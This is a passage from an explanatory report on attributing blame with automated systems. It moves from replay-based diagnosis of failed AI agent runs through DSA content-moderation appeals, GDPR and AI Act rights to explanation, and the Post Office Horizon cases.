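The top model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. The models had similar scores but named the same step in a run only 62% of the time. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models preferred, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

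In one run, an agent handling late deliveries sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the task then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once for the placebo. Two Claude models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and the task succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. The same failure could therefore be repaired in at least two places, which supports In and colleagues' view that a single label can be wrong in principle. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the task never succeeded, although it succeeded three times with the placebo.

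If changing a step repairs a run, that doesn't show the original step was a mistake. Looking up an extra order may rescue a run in which skipping the lookup was sensible, just as leaving home a minute later would have saved Ruiz. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures whether an intervention works, which need not identify the earliest cause.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, and found an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished. By convention, the label then goes on the step where it gave up, which is usually the last. In their data, always blaming the last step, without reading the run,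 was right 67% to 96% of the time.

### Copies that were not the same

All of this assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested that in November 2026, using a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They saved 24 mid-run states, restored each one, and compared how the restored and original runs continued. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation.

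The restored snapshots matched the saved ones exactly, but the restored runs still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The saved states lacked the program's position in its sequence of "random" numbers. A starting number called a seed determines the whole sequence. By the middle of a run, the original might have used 40 numbers and be about to use the 41st. The restored copy had the same seed but started again from the first number, so a tool call that failed in the original might work in the copy. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched.

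The common-sense check of comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong place. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a fresh run that repeated all the earlier steps, revealed the error.

If a random tool failure caused the original run to fail, a replayed copy may succeed whatever the developer changes, because the tool may work the second time. The changed step then gets the blame. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not show that this happens in practice. Their script retried each tool until it worked, so the final grade was the same in every case, but a real agent might not keep retrying. They conclude that anyone who attributes a failure by replay should measure and report how well the restored run matches the original. They found no earlier method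 that does this.

Canale and Soulis partly do this. Their simulated shop involves no chance, and before each intervention they check that repeating the recorded actions reproduces every recorded result exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats whether a reconstructed failure is good enough to analyse as a separate question.

Exact replay may be impossible when the agent runs on a company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four repeats they could compare gave the same text. With such models, a developer can only re-run the changed and unchanged versions many times and compare their success rates.

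### What a crash or a quarrel can borrow

Pell's insurer can test the software that judged Costa's collision by submitting the same file ten times and seeing whether the suggested range changes. The insurer could then alter one fact, such as the broken brake light, and see how far the range moves. This would show how much the verdict depends on the brake light, but not whether the light contributed to the crash, which nobody can re-run.

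The first check matters because a model's answers on individual failures can change even when its average score barely does. Canale and Soulis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failures twice. Its average score went from 37.1 to 33.5, but it named the same step in only 74% of the runs. A developer who compares average scores would call the model stable, but Costa has only one claim, and a stable average doesn't help if a second attempt would have given a different answer.

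In and colleagues keep the share of experts who marked each step, while the crash-video labels for AITP and CADD record only the final answer. Labels for fault splits could also record expert disagreement. This would be very useful near a legal cutoff, for example if two reviewers put the claimant's share of fault at 45% and one put it at 55%.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's five copies are like two crash reconstruction engineers who work from the same diagram and police measurements. The engineers will probably agree, but they will both be wrong if the diagram leaves out a parked van that blocked a driver's view. Their agreement would be reassuring only if they had separate evidence.

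Researchers could plant causes in simulated collisions and test whether video models find them, although Xu and Gao's results suggest first checking whether the planted crashes look different. A simulator could also re-run a real crash in a sense, but its answer would come from its equations and someone's assumptions about the drivers. A developer can restart the checker 20 times and learn that it misses old prices 60% of the time, but nobody can repeat Hale's moment at the red light, and figures for other drivers can't replace that test.

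The purpose of the blame also differs. The developer mostly wants to know which part to fix, and can fix the checker without deciding whether it deserved more blame than the searcher. If the verdict is wrong, the team will keep sending old prices and the developer will notice. An error in the 30% assigned to Ruiz could cost Ruiz up to $12,000, and nothing afterwards will reveal it.

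## Content moderation and appeals under the Digital Services Act

A social media company that suspends the wrong person may never find out unless that person complains. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to hear such complaints and publish how many succeed.

When two people are fighting, content moderation assigns blame as well as sorting posts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose Brandt and Novak are arguing about a cycle lane in a Facebook group. Brandt writes, "People like you belong under a bus." Novak answers, "Under a bus? You first." Brandt deletes the first comment and reports the second as a threat, and Facebook suspends Novak's account. To judge this properly, a moderator would have to work out who provoked whom, whether Novak was threatening Brandt or only answering back, and whether Brandt reported the comment in good faith. Unlike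 a chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel, Facebook had the whole exchange, at least until Brandt deleted the first comment.

### One comment at a time

A simple moderation classifier takes the text of one post and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold and may send doubtful ones to a person. On its own, "Under a bus? You first" reads like a wish for somebody's death, but as a reply to Brandt's comment it is a retort that reuses Brandt's own words.

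Scoring comments one at a time can also miss harassment. Someone who writes "Still single?" under every one of a former partner's photos for a month is harassing them, but none of those comments would score high.

In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) had people label comments from Wikipedia discussions as toxic or not, with and without the discussion's title and the previous comment. Context made some comments seem more toxic and others less. In one experiment, about 5% of comments got the opposite label when the annotators couldn't see the context. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) relabelled part of a widely used collection of tweets, and their annotators called fewer tweets abusive when they could read what came before.

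Most comments on Wikipedia are not part of a fight, so the share is probably higher than five per cent among reported comments, which are the ones people lose their accounts over.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also gave the context to a range of classifiers and found no evidence that it improved their performance. They suspected that the training data contained too few comments whose meaning depends on context. Current language models would probably do better if the platform gave them the whole thread, but a label of "toxic" or "not toxic" would still not identify who started the exchange.

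### The statement of reasons

Novak's first protection is Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Facebook must send Novak a clear and specific statement of reasons, which covers:

- what the restriction is, and how long it lasts
- the facts behind it, including whether somebody's report prompted it
- whether software detected the comment, and whether software took the decision
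- the law or the platform rule that Novak broke, and why the comment broke it
- how to challenge the decision

The platform names the person who reported the comment only where strictly necessary, so Novak will probably not learn that it was Brandt.

With a statement like that, Novak could see that Facebook took the comment for a threat and could respond. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, based on cases in Germany, that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often tells users only that they broke "a" guideline, without naming it. Meta replied that it gives reasons as the Act requires.

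Platforms also send their statements, without personal details, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months (about 21 million a day), and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to how often decisions about quarrels are automated, because the most common grounds include unsafe products and missing consumer information. Software can check a product listing more easily than it can judge a reply in an argument.

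### The complaint, and who reads it

Under Article 20, Novak has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the comment broke no law or rule, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The Act doesn't set a number of days or define how much a person has to do, so an employee who approves a thousand machine-written rejections without reading them might arguably satisfy the wording.

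Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts in May 2026 because Meta had taken down the Facebook account linked to them. The appeal link led to a message saying that Meta was reviewing the documents, although Soza Martínez had not sent any. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a person always reviews an appeal, and how an appeal could work if the same system judges it.

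Until now, Novak could not have mentioned Brandt's comment in an appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or send evidence. On 30 November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to add a text box and let users attach up to three files (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Meta has four months to carry out these legally binding commitments (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

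This will help Novak only if Novak took a screenshot before Brandt deleted the comment. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 complaints about Meta's restrictions across Europe this year, wants to know who will examine the files and how much of that work will be automated. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, adds that the Commission has only closed this part of the case and has not found that Meta complies with all the rules in this area.

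### An outside ruling that does not bind

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets Novak take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its ruling. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that people who reported a post can also use these bodies if the platform left it up.

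One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and check whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. This check suits most users, because the European Commission reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not because a post was illegal.

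From April 2025 to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and it took 65 days on average to decide one. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for the cases in which its staff saw the content:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the user's post | nearly 600 | 52% |
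| A harmful post left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | about 2,900 | 59% |

Harassment and bullying is the category closest to Novak's case. In that category, the centre overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave a post up, agreeing with the platforms more often than it did overall. The numbers are small, but they would fit the idea that quarrels are hard for outsiders to judge.

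In the other 72% of its decisions (more than 7,000), the platform didn't send the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those defaults as platform mistakes would give a badly misleading overturn rate of 88%. The defaults mostly concern suspended accounts. Meta faced more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts and sent the content in fewer than 100. The 35% for suspensions therefore rests on the few cases where a platform handed over its evidence, and platforms may have found it easier to do so when the evidence was good.

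Winning by default doesn't restore the account. The centre gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its rulings. Of more than 1,000 decisions on posts that civil society groups had reported, it knows of only a handful that the platforms followed. Platforms sometimes told it they couldn't find the content, although the user had supplied all the details the two sides had agreed were needed.

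In a suspension case, the centre asks for the last item that allegedly broke the rules, which for Novak is "Under a bus? You first". The staff reviewing it would have little more context than the classifier did unless Novak describes the rest of the quarrel on the form.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the Commission. The share has apparently been higher recently. Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that total, and Google did not publish the outcomes of another 17.8 million complaints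 that Google Search received.

The share of complaints that lead to a reversal depends on who complains, so a 39% reversal rate does not show that platforms get 39% of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts and 1,000 of the suspensions are mistakes, an error rate of 10%. If 400 of the wrongly suspended users complain, along with 600 of the others, and reviewers judge every complaint correctly, the platform reverses 400 of 1,000 suspensions, or 40%. If the complaint form is hard to find, so that only 50 of the wrongly suspended users complain, while 950 spammers file complaints by script, the reversal rate falls to 5% even though the platform has made the same number of mistakes.

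The reviewers can also be wrong. If the program that suspended Novak also reviews the complaint, it will probably reach the same verdict, and a platform that handled every complaint this way would report a very low reversal rate. A high rate may mean that the first decisions were careless or that the reviews were thorough.

Platforms may prefer to compare the 17.7 million reversals with the roughly 3.8 billion restrictions imposed in six months, which gives a rate of about 0.5%. This figure is rough because the periods and platforms don't match and some complaints come from people who wanted a post removed. It is also closer to a minimum error rate than to an estimate, because most people who lose a post never complain.

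To measure its error rate, a platform would need people to review a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed, with the conversation in view. Since early 2026 platforms have had to report in a common format, which the European Commission welcomes in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) because it makes their reports comparable. But comparing two platforms' reversal rates would still tell us little about which is fairer.

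### The account bans of 2025

On 4 June 2025 Meta disabled the Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts of a man in Aberdeen whom news reports call David. Its system had flagged him for breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. He denied it, and nobody explained what he had allegedly done. Meta rejected his appeal. On 3 July journalists raised his case with the company, which restored the accounts within hours and sent an email that read, "We're sorry that we got this wrong", as Arise TV reported.

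The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people complained of similar mistakes that year, and that more than 500 contacted the BBC. Some had lost years of photographs or the customers of a small business, and some were worried about the police. An accusation of child abuse is far worse than an accusation of rudeness, and these people had no way to clear their names with anyone who knew of the accusation.

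Meta admitted to a fault affecting Facebook Groups in June but denied any wider problem, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. Meta also said that both people and AI enforce its rules. On 18 July, it expanded those rules so that it could disable an account for liking or saving abuse content, according to Schneider (2025) in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*. The earlier rules mentioned only restricting some features. In principle, Meta could now disable someone's account over an accidental tap.

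Press attention worked for David. Others paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support staff, but that didn't always help. Ann Austin, who runs a platform for artists from Hamburg, subscribed on both Instagram and Facebook to get this access. She reached a person only once, and that person couldn't do anything. Meta later disabled the account permanently.

The Digital Services Act could not have helped David, because Aberdeen is outside the EU. Someone in Hamburg facing the same accusation would have had the right to be given reasons and to complain, but Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about child abuse material.

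In March 2026 Meta mistakenly marked for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband and has nearly a million followers, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not appeal again, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta restricted the Brazilian president's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida that autumn, and blamed errors in its systems each time.

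### What users make of an appeal

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people who faced an unfavourable moderation decision were given either one of several forms of appeal or none. No form of appeal did better than having none at making the decision seem fair, accountable or trustworthy, or at making people feel in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation and to inconsistent enforcement, which a reviewer of a single case cannot fix.

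In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a set of moderation decisions and attributed each at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People found the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithm or the juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it.

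So Brandt and Novak would probably rate the same careful review very differently, and a platform can't show that its appeals work by surveying the people who use them. These experiments measured impressions, and an appeal that let Novak submit the deleted comment might make far more verdicts correct without making anyone feel better about the platform. Users who won by default and got nothing back write to Appeals Centre Europe every week in frustration, which suggests that results matter more than procedure.

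### Speed, and the people who get hurt

The platforms' main argument is scale. They restrict about 21 million items a day in the EU and must check far more harmless ones to find them. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than its staff and find 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

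If that is right, replacing staff with AI would protect users on both sides. But Meta gives the 13% figure without the starting error rate or who decided what counted as an error. The figure is also a rate per decision, so the total number of errors could still rise. If staff get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the new tools would get 87 wrong, but if the tools made ten times as many decisions, they would make 870 mistakes.

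The second argument is that delay hurts victims. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, gave its first ruling on an account ban. It agreed that Meta was right to disable an Instagram account permanently for severe threats, but found that Meta's delay had left a journalist at "intolerable risk", according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. Appeals Centre Europe's figures support the same concern. It disagreed with platforms more often over posts they had left up than over posts they had removed, and in hate speech cases it overturned 70% of decisions to leave the post up. A platform that became more reluctant to act on reports would spare some people like Novak but leave more people exposed to abuse.

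Critics can accept all of this and still object to how appeals work. The need for speed justifies hiding a comment within seconds, but not deleting 20 years of someone's photographs before a person has looked at the case. In the Oversight Board's case, the delay also hurt the account holder, because he had fewer chances to correct his behaviour. The Board also heard from many users who could not appeal or never got an explanation. Many thought Meta had decided automatically, "with no human oversight, even on appeals", according to a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

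Appeals also take much less work than moderation. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints Maynard counted, the largest platforms would together have needed about 5,100 reviewers on shift every day. That is expensive but not impossible. Meta has instead cut thousands of jobs this year, including those of people who did this work.

### What the person who reported finds out

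Brandt's report may have been dishonest, but Article 23 would not penalize it. Under that article, a platform must, after a warning, stop processing reports for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. It must consider the number of such reports, their share of all the person's reports, the seriousness of the consequences and, if possible, the person's intent. Brandt made only one report, and it was not manifestly unfounded because the comment does look like a threat. Twenty friends of Brandt who each reported Novak once would probably avoid the sanction too. The rule also covers people who keep making unfounded complaints, so a platform could temporarily stop processing complaints from a user who appeals every removal.

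Under Article 16, a platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Facebook would therefore tell Brandt that it had acted against Novak's comment. If Novak's complaint then succeeded, Article 20 would require Facebook to inform Novak, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to tell Brandt about the reversal. Appeals Centre Europe also sends its decision to the platform and the user who brought the dispute.

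Brandt may not deserve to be told about the reversal, but most people who report threats are not like Brandt. Someone who reported a stalker could find the stalker's comments back online without warning, after a complaint in which nobody asked for their side. They would have good grounds to challenge the reversal if they heard about it in time. A platform could send both them and Brandt a short notice with the reason, and Brandt would then learn that a reviewer had read the comment about the bus.

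## Legal rights to reasons and human review

Facebook owes Novak reasons and a hearing because the Digital Services Act covers online platforms. The Act doesn't cover an insurer settling a car crash, so a driver who objects to a fault split has to rely on other laws. Suppose Ruiz and Hale had their crash in Germany. Hale's insurer runs the file through its software, puts 30% of the fault on Ruiz for not signalling, and offers €28,000 for a loss of €40,000.

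The EU's motor insurance directive is useful, though it has nothing to do with software. It lets Ruiz sue Hale's insurer directly and requires the insurer to answer the claim within three months, with a reasoned offer if it accepts liability and a reasoned reply if it doesn't. But the insurer could give "you failed to signal" as its reason without mentioning that a program proposed the 30%.

### When a fault split is an automated decision

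Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ruiz doesn't have to invoke this right, because the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats the article as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

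None of these clearly allows Hale's insurer to automate the deduction. Ruiz has no contract with that insurer and has not consented to anything. German law lets software decide claims under an insurance contract if the decision grants what the person asked for. On that wording, a program could pay Ruiz the full €40,000 without human review, but it couldn't deduct €12,000.

Where an exception applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR doesn't specify what the reviewer must examine, or require the reviewer to be someone other than the adjuster who handled the claim.

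The insurer's obvious reply is that its adjuster made the decision and the software only advised. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made a similar argument in the 2023 case, saying that its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used or how it weighted them.

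The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

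### What an adjuster's signature changes

After that ruling, a signature alone is unlikely to take Ruiz's case outside Article 22, since a bank employee may well have signed the loan refusal too. Whether the article applies depends on how much the adjuster relies on the software.

An adjuster who can't open the footage and accepts every proposed split is in much the same position as the banks that relied on SCHUFA's scores. The adjuster makes the decision when they watch the footage, read both statements and are free to depart from the range.

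In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. Guidelines from European data protection authorities similarly require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

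Hale's insurer could still try to argue that the SCHUFA case was different because it involved three parties (an agency, a lender and a borrower). If the insurer runs its own software, only two parties are involved, and the insurer can itself explain the program. That argument is much weaker if the insurer buys its ranges from an outside supplier and knows little about how the supplier calculates them. Even if the insurer built the software, the judges' broad reading of "decision" would help Ruiz, though they wrote it for the circumstances of SCHUFA.

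Under this rule, Ruiz keeps the rights in Article 22, including the right to contest, if the adjuster does almost nothing, but loses them if the adjuster does enough work, even though the software may still have shaped the figure. Ruiz can't tell from the offer letter how much the adjuster did. A company has to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully, so a regulator could reasonably ask the insurer for proof of the review, such as a record of which documents the adjuster opened.

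### What the insurer has to explain

If Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles Ruiz to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. The credit firm told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

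The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the firm from explaining. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

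An adequate explanation for Ruiz could be short. The insurer might write that the software concluded from Hale's statement that Ruiz's indicator was off, and that it would have put Ruiz's share at 10% if the indicator had been on. (These figures are invented.) Ruiz would then know that the finding about the indicator makes a difference of €8,000, and could try to get the car's log of whether it was on.

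An explanation can also be false, and Ruiz would have trouble finding out. The expert appointed by the Vienna court in the credit case wanted the firm to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require the firm to give her that list.

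The ruling did limit what a company can hide. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the judges held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. So even if Ruiz never sees the weights in the insurer's software, a judge could examine them and check whether the explanation matches.

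Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR goes further, arguably entitling people to test the model with alternative inputs, to learn how uncertain its output was in their case, and to submit evidence it did not use. They concede that this would cost companies money and might expose proprietary information, but say that the right to contest would otherwise be meaningless. The 2025 judgment partly supports them, since telling Ruiz how much the indicator counted answers one "what if" question. But the insurer chose that question, and the judgment does not require the insurer to answer others that Ruiz might choose.

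Even where Article 22 doesn't apply, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have errors corrected. For Ruiz, this should include the recorded statement, the transcript and the answers the software extracted from it. It probably also includes the 30%, since the CJEU confirmed that personal data can include data a company generates itself. The insurer could object that Hale's statement is also Hale's data, but it would have to look for a way to share what concerns Ruiz rather than refuse the whole request.

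None of this gets Ruiz the €12,000. A data protection regulator can order the insurer to explain its software or review the claim, but it doesn't decide who was at fault in a crash. Ruiz would need an ordinary civil court for that.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the adjuster's signature would not rule it out. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk AI system, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the person can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

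Unfortunately for Ruiz, motor claims don't appear to be on the list. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which doesn't include dividing fault after a crash. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. *The Commission just told insurers how high-risk AI will be classified* (Lehtmets, 2026) reports that they also discuss motor insurance, but guidelines can only interpret the list.

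The rules change if the dispute goes to a judge or an arbitrator. The high-risk list includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that this includes arbitration, where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A program that helps an arbitrator set Ruiz's share could therefore be high-risk, while the same program used by an adjuster is not. Adjusters decide fault for far more drivers than arbitrators do.

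It isn't clear when Article 86 takes effect either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. The Act's July 2026 amendments did not change that general date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and did not mention Article 86. But they postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, which now applies to systems on this list from 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that nothing is legally high-risk until then, so nobody owes an explanation yet. The person asking for one could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

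If a high-risk system is already in use when the EU AI Act's high-risk provisions start to apply, the Act covers its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, an arbitration body that adopts a program in 2026 and leaves it unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

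### Drivers and couriers who work through an app

Suppose Ruiz was delivering food when the crash happened, and the delivery platform's software blames Ruiz and suspends the account. Ruiz would have stronger rights against the platform than against Hale's insurer. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers decisions that software makes or merely supports, and it protects self-employed couriers as well as employees.

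The platform must send Ruiz a written statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and provide a contact person to discuss it with. If Ruiz asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed Ruiz's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

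The directive also requires that reviewers have the training and authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. The GDPR gives no such protection to an adjuster who has a weekly target and a manager who asks about every departure from the suggested range.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive binds governments, so Ruiz could not enforce it directly against a private platform in a country that missed the deadline. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and Ruiz would otherwise rely on the GDPR.

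### England: a narrower ban and a presumption about computers

If the crash had happened in Leeds, Ruiz would rely on the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, which Parliament loosened in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act removes the general ban on solely automated decisions, so companies may let software make significant decisions if they tell the person about them and allow the person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. An English insurer could therefore let a program set the 30%, but would face the stricter rule if the program also calculated compensation for Ruiz's broken wrist.

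The Act is more direct than EU law about whether a person's signature stops a decision from being solely automated. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so approval by an adjuster who accepts a range without reading the file should not count as involvement.

If Ruiz sued, the case might depend on a machine's record, such as the speed and braking data from Hale's car. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping that rule, and Parliament did so. There were decent reasons to drop it, since courts handle huge numbers of routine computer records, such as phone bills and breath tests,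 and proving every machine reliable would take a lot of time for little benefit.

The presumption requires the other party to first produce some evidence of a fault. That is reasonable when the fault would be visible, as when a phone bill lists a call made while the phone was disconnected. It works badly when the evidence is inside a system that only the opponent can examine.

### The Post Office and Horizon

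Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, at about the time the old rule ended. Thousands of branches are run by subpostmasters, who are independent business people, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters were prosecuted, about 700 of them by the Post Office.

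Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington. In 2004 the Horizon accounting system began to show shortfalls there, and he rang the helpline repeatedly because he suspected the computer. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to show that the branch's accounts were wrong because he had signed them, and concluded in 2007 that Horizon had been working properly. The order to pay the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

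Castleton had no practical way to meet that burden. He could see the totals on his own screen, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the records of known faults. Each Post Office win also made the next case harder for subpostmasters, because the Post Office could cite it as a sign that Horizon was reliable.

Only a group of 555 claimants, with outside funding and their own computer expert, managed to get Horizon properly examined. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including that of Seema Misra, who had been jailed while pregnant. It found that the Post Office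 had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office was victim, investigator and prosecutor at once, and it withheld material it had a legal duty to disclose, including evidence that rebutted the presumption. But a rule that requires the accused to find the fault first gives a dishonest or careless opponent a good reason not to look for one.

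In Ruiz's case, the presumption would matter most for readings such as the log from Hale's car. It doesn't help show whether the 30% is right, because a program can run as its developers intended and still divide fault badly. An English judge would probably treat the split as an opinion and want to hear from an expert who could defend it.

Reform has focused on criminal trials. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how courts should treat evidence produced by software in criminal proceedings. A change limited to those proceedings would not help Ruiz, and would not have helped Castleton, whom the Post Office sued in a civil court.

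## An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In arbitration, the parties agree on a neutral person to settle their dispute privately. The decision usually binds them, and courts rarely review it. Car insurers take their disputes over fault to Arbitration Forums on these terms. By contrast, nobody asked Castleton whether Horizon's figures should decide his case, and Ruiz has no say in which software Hale's insurer uses.

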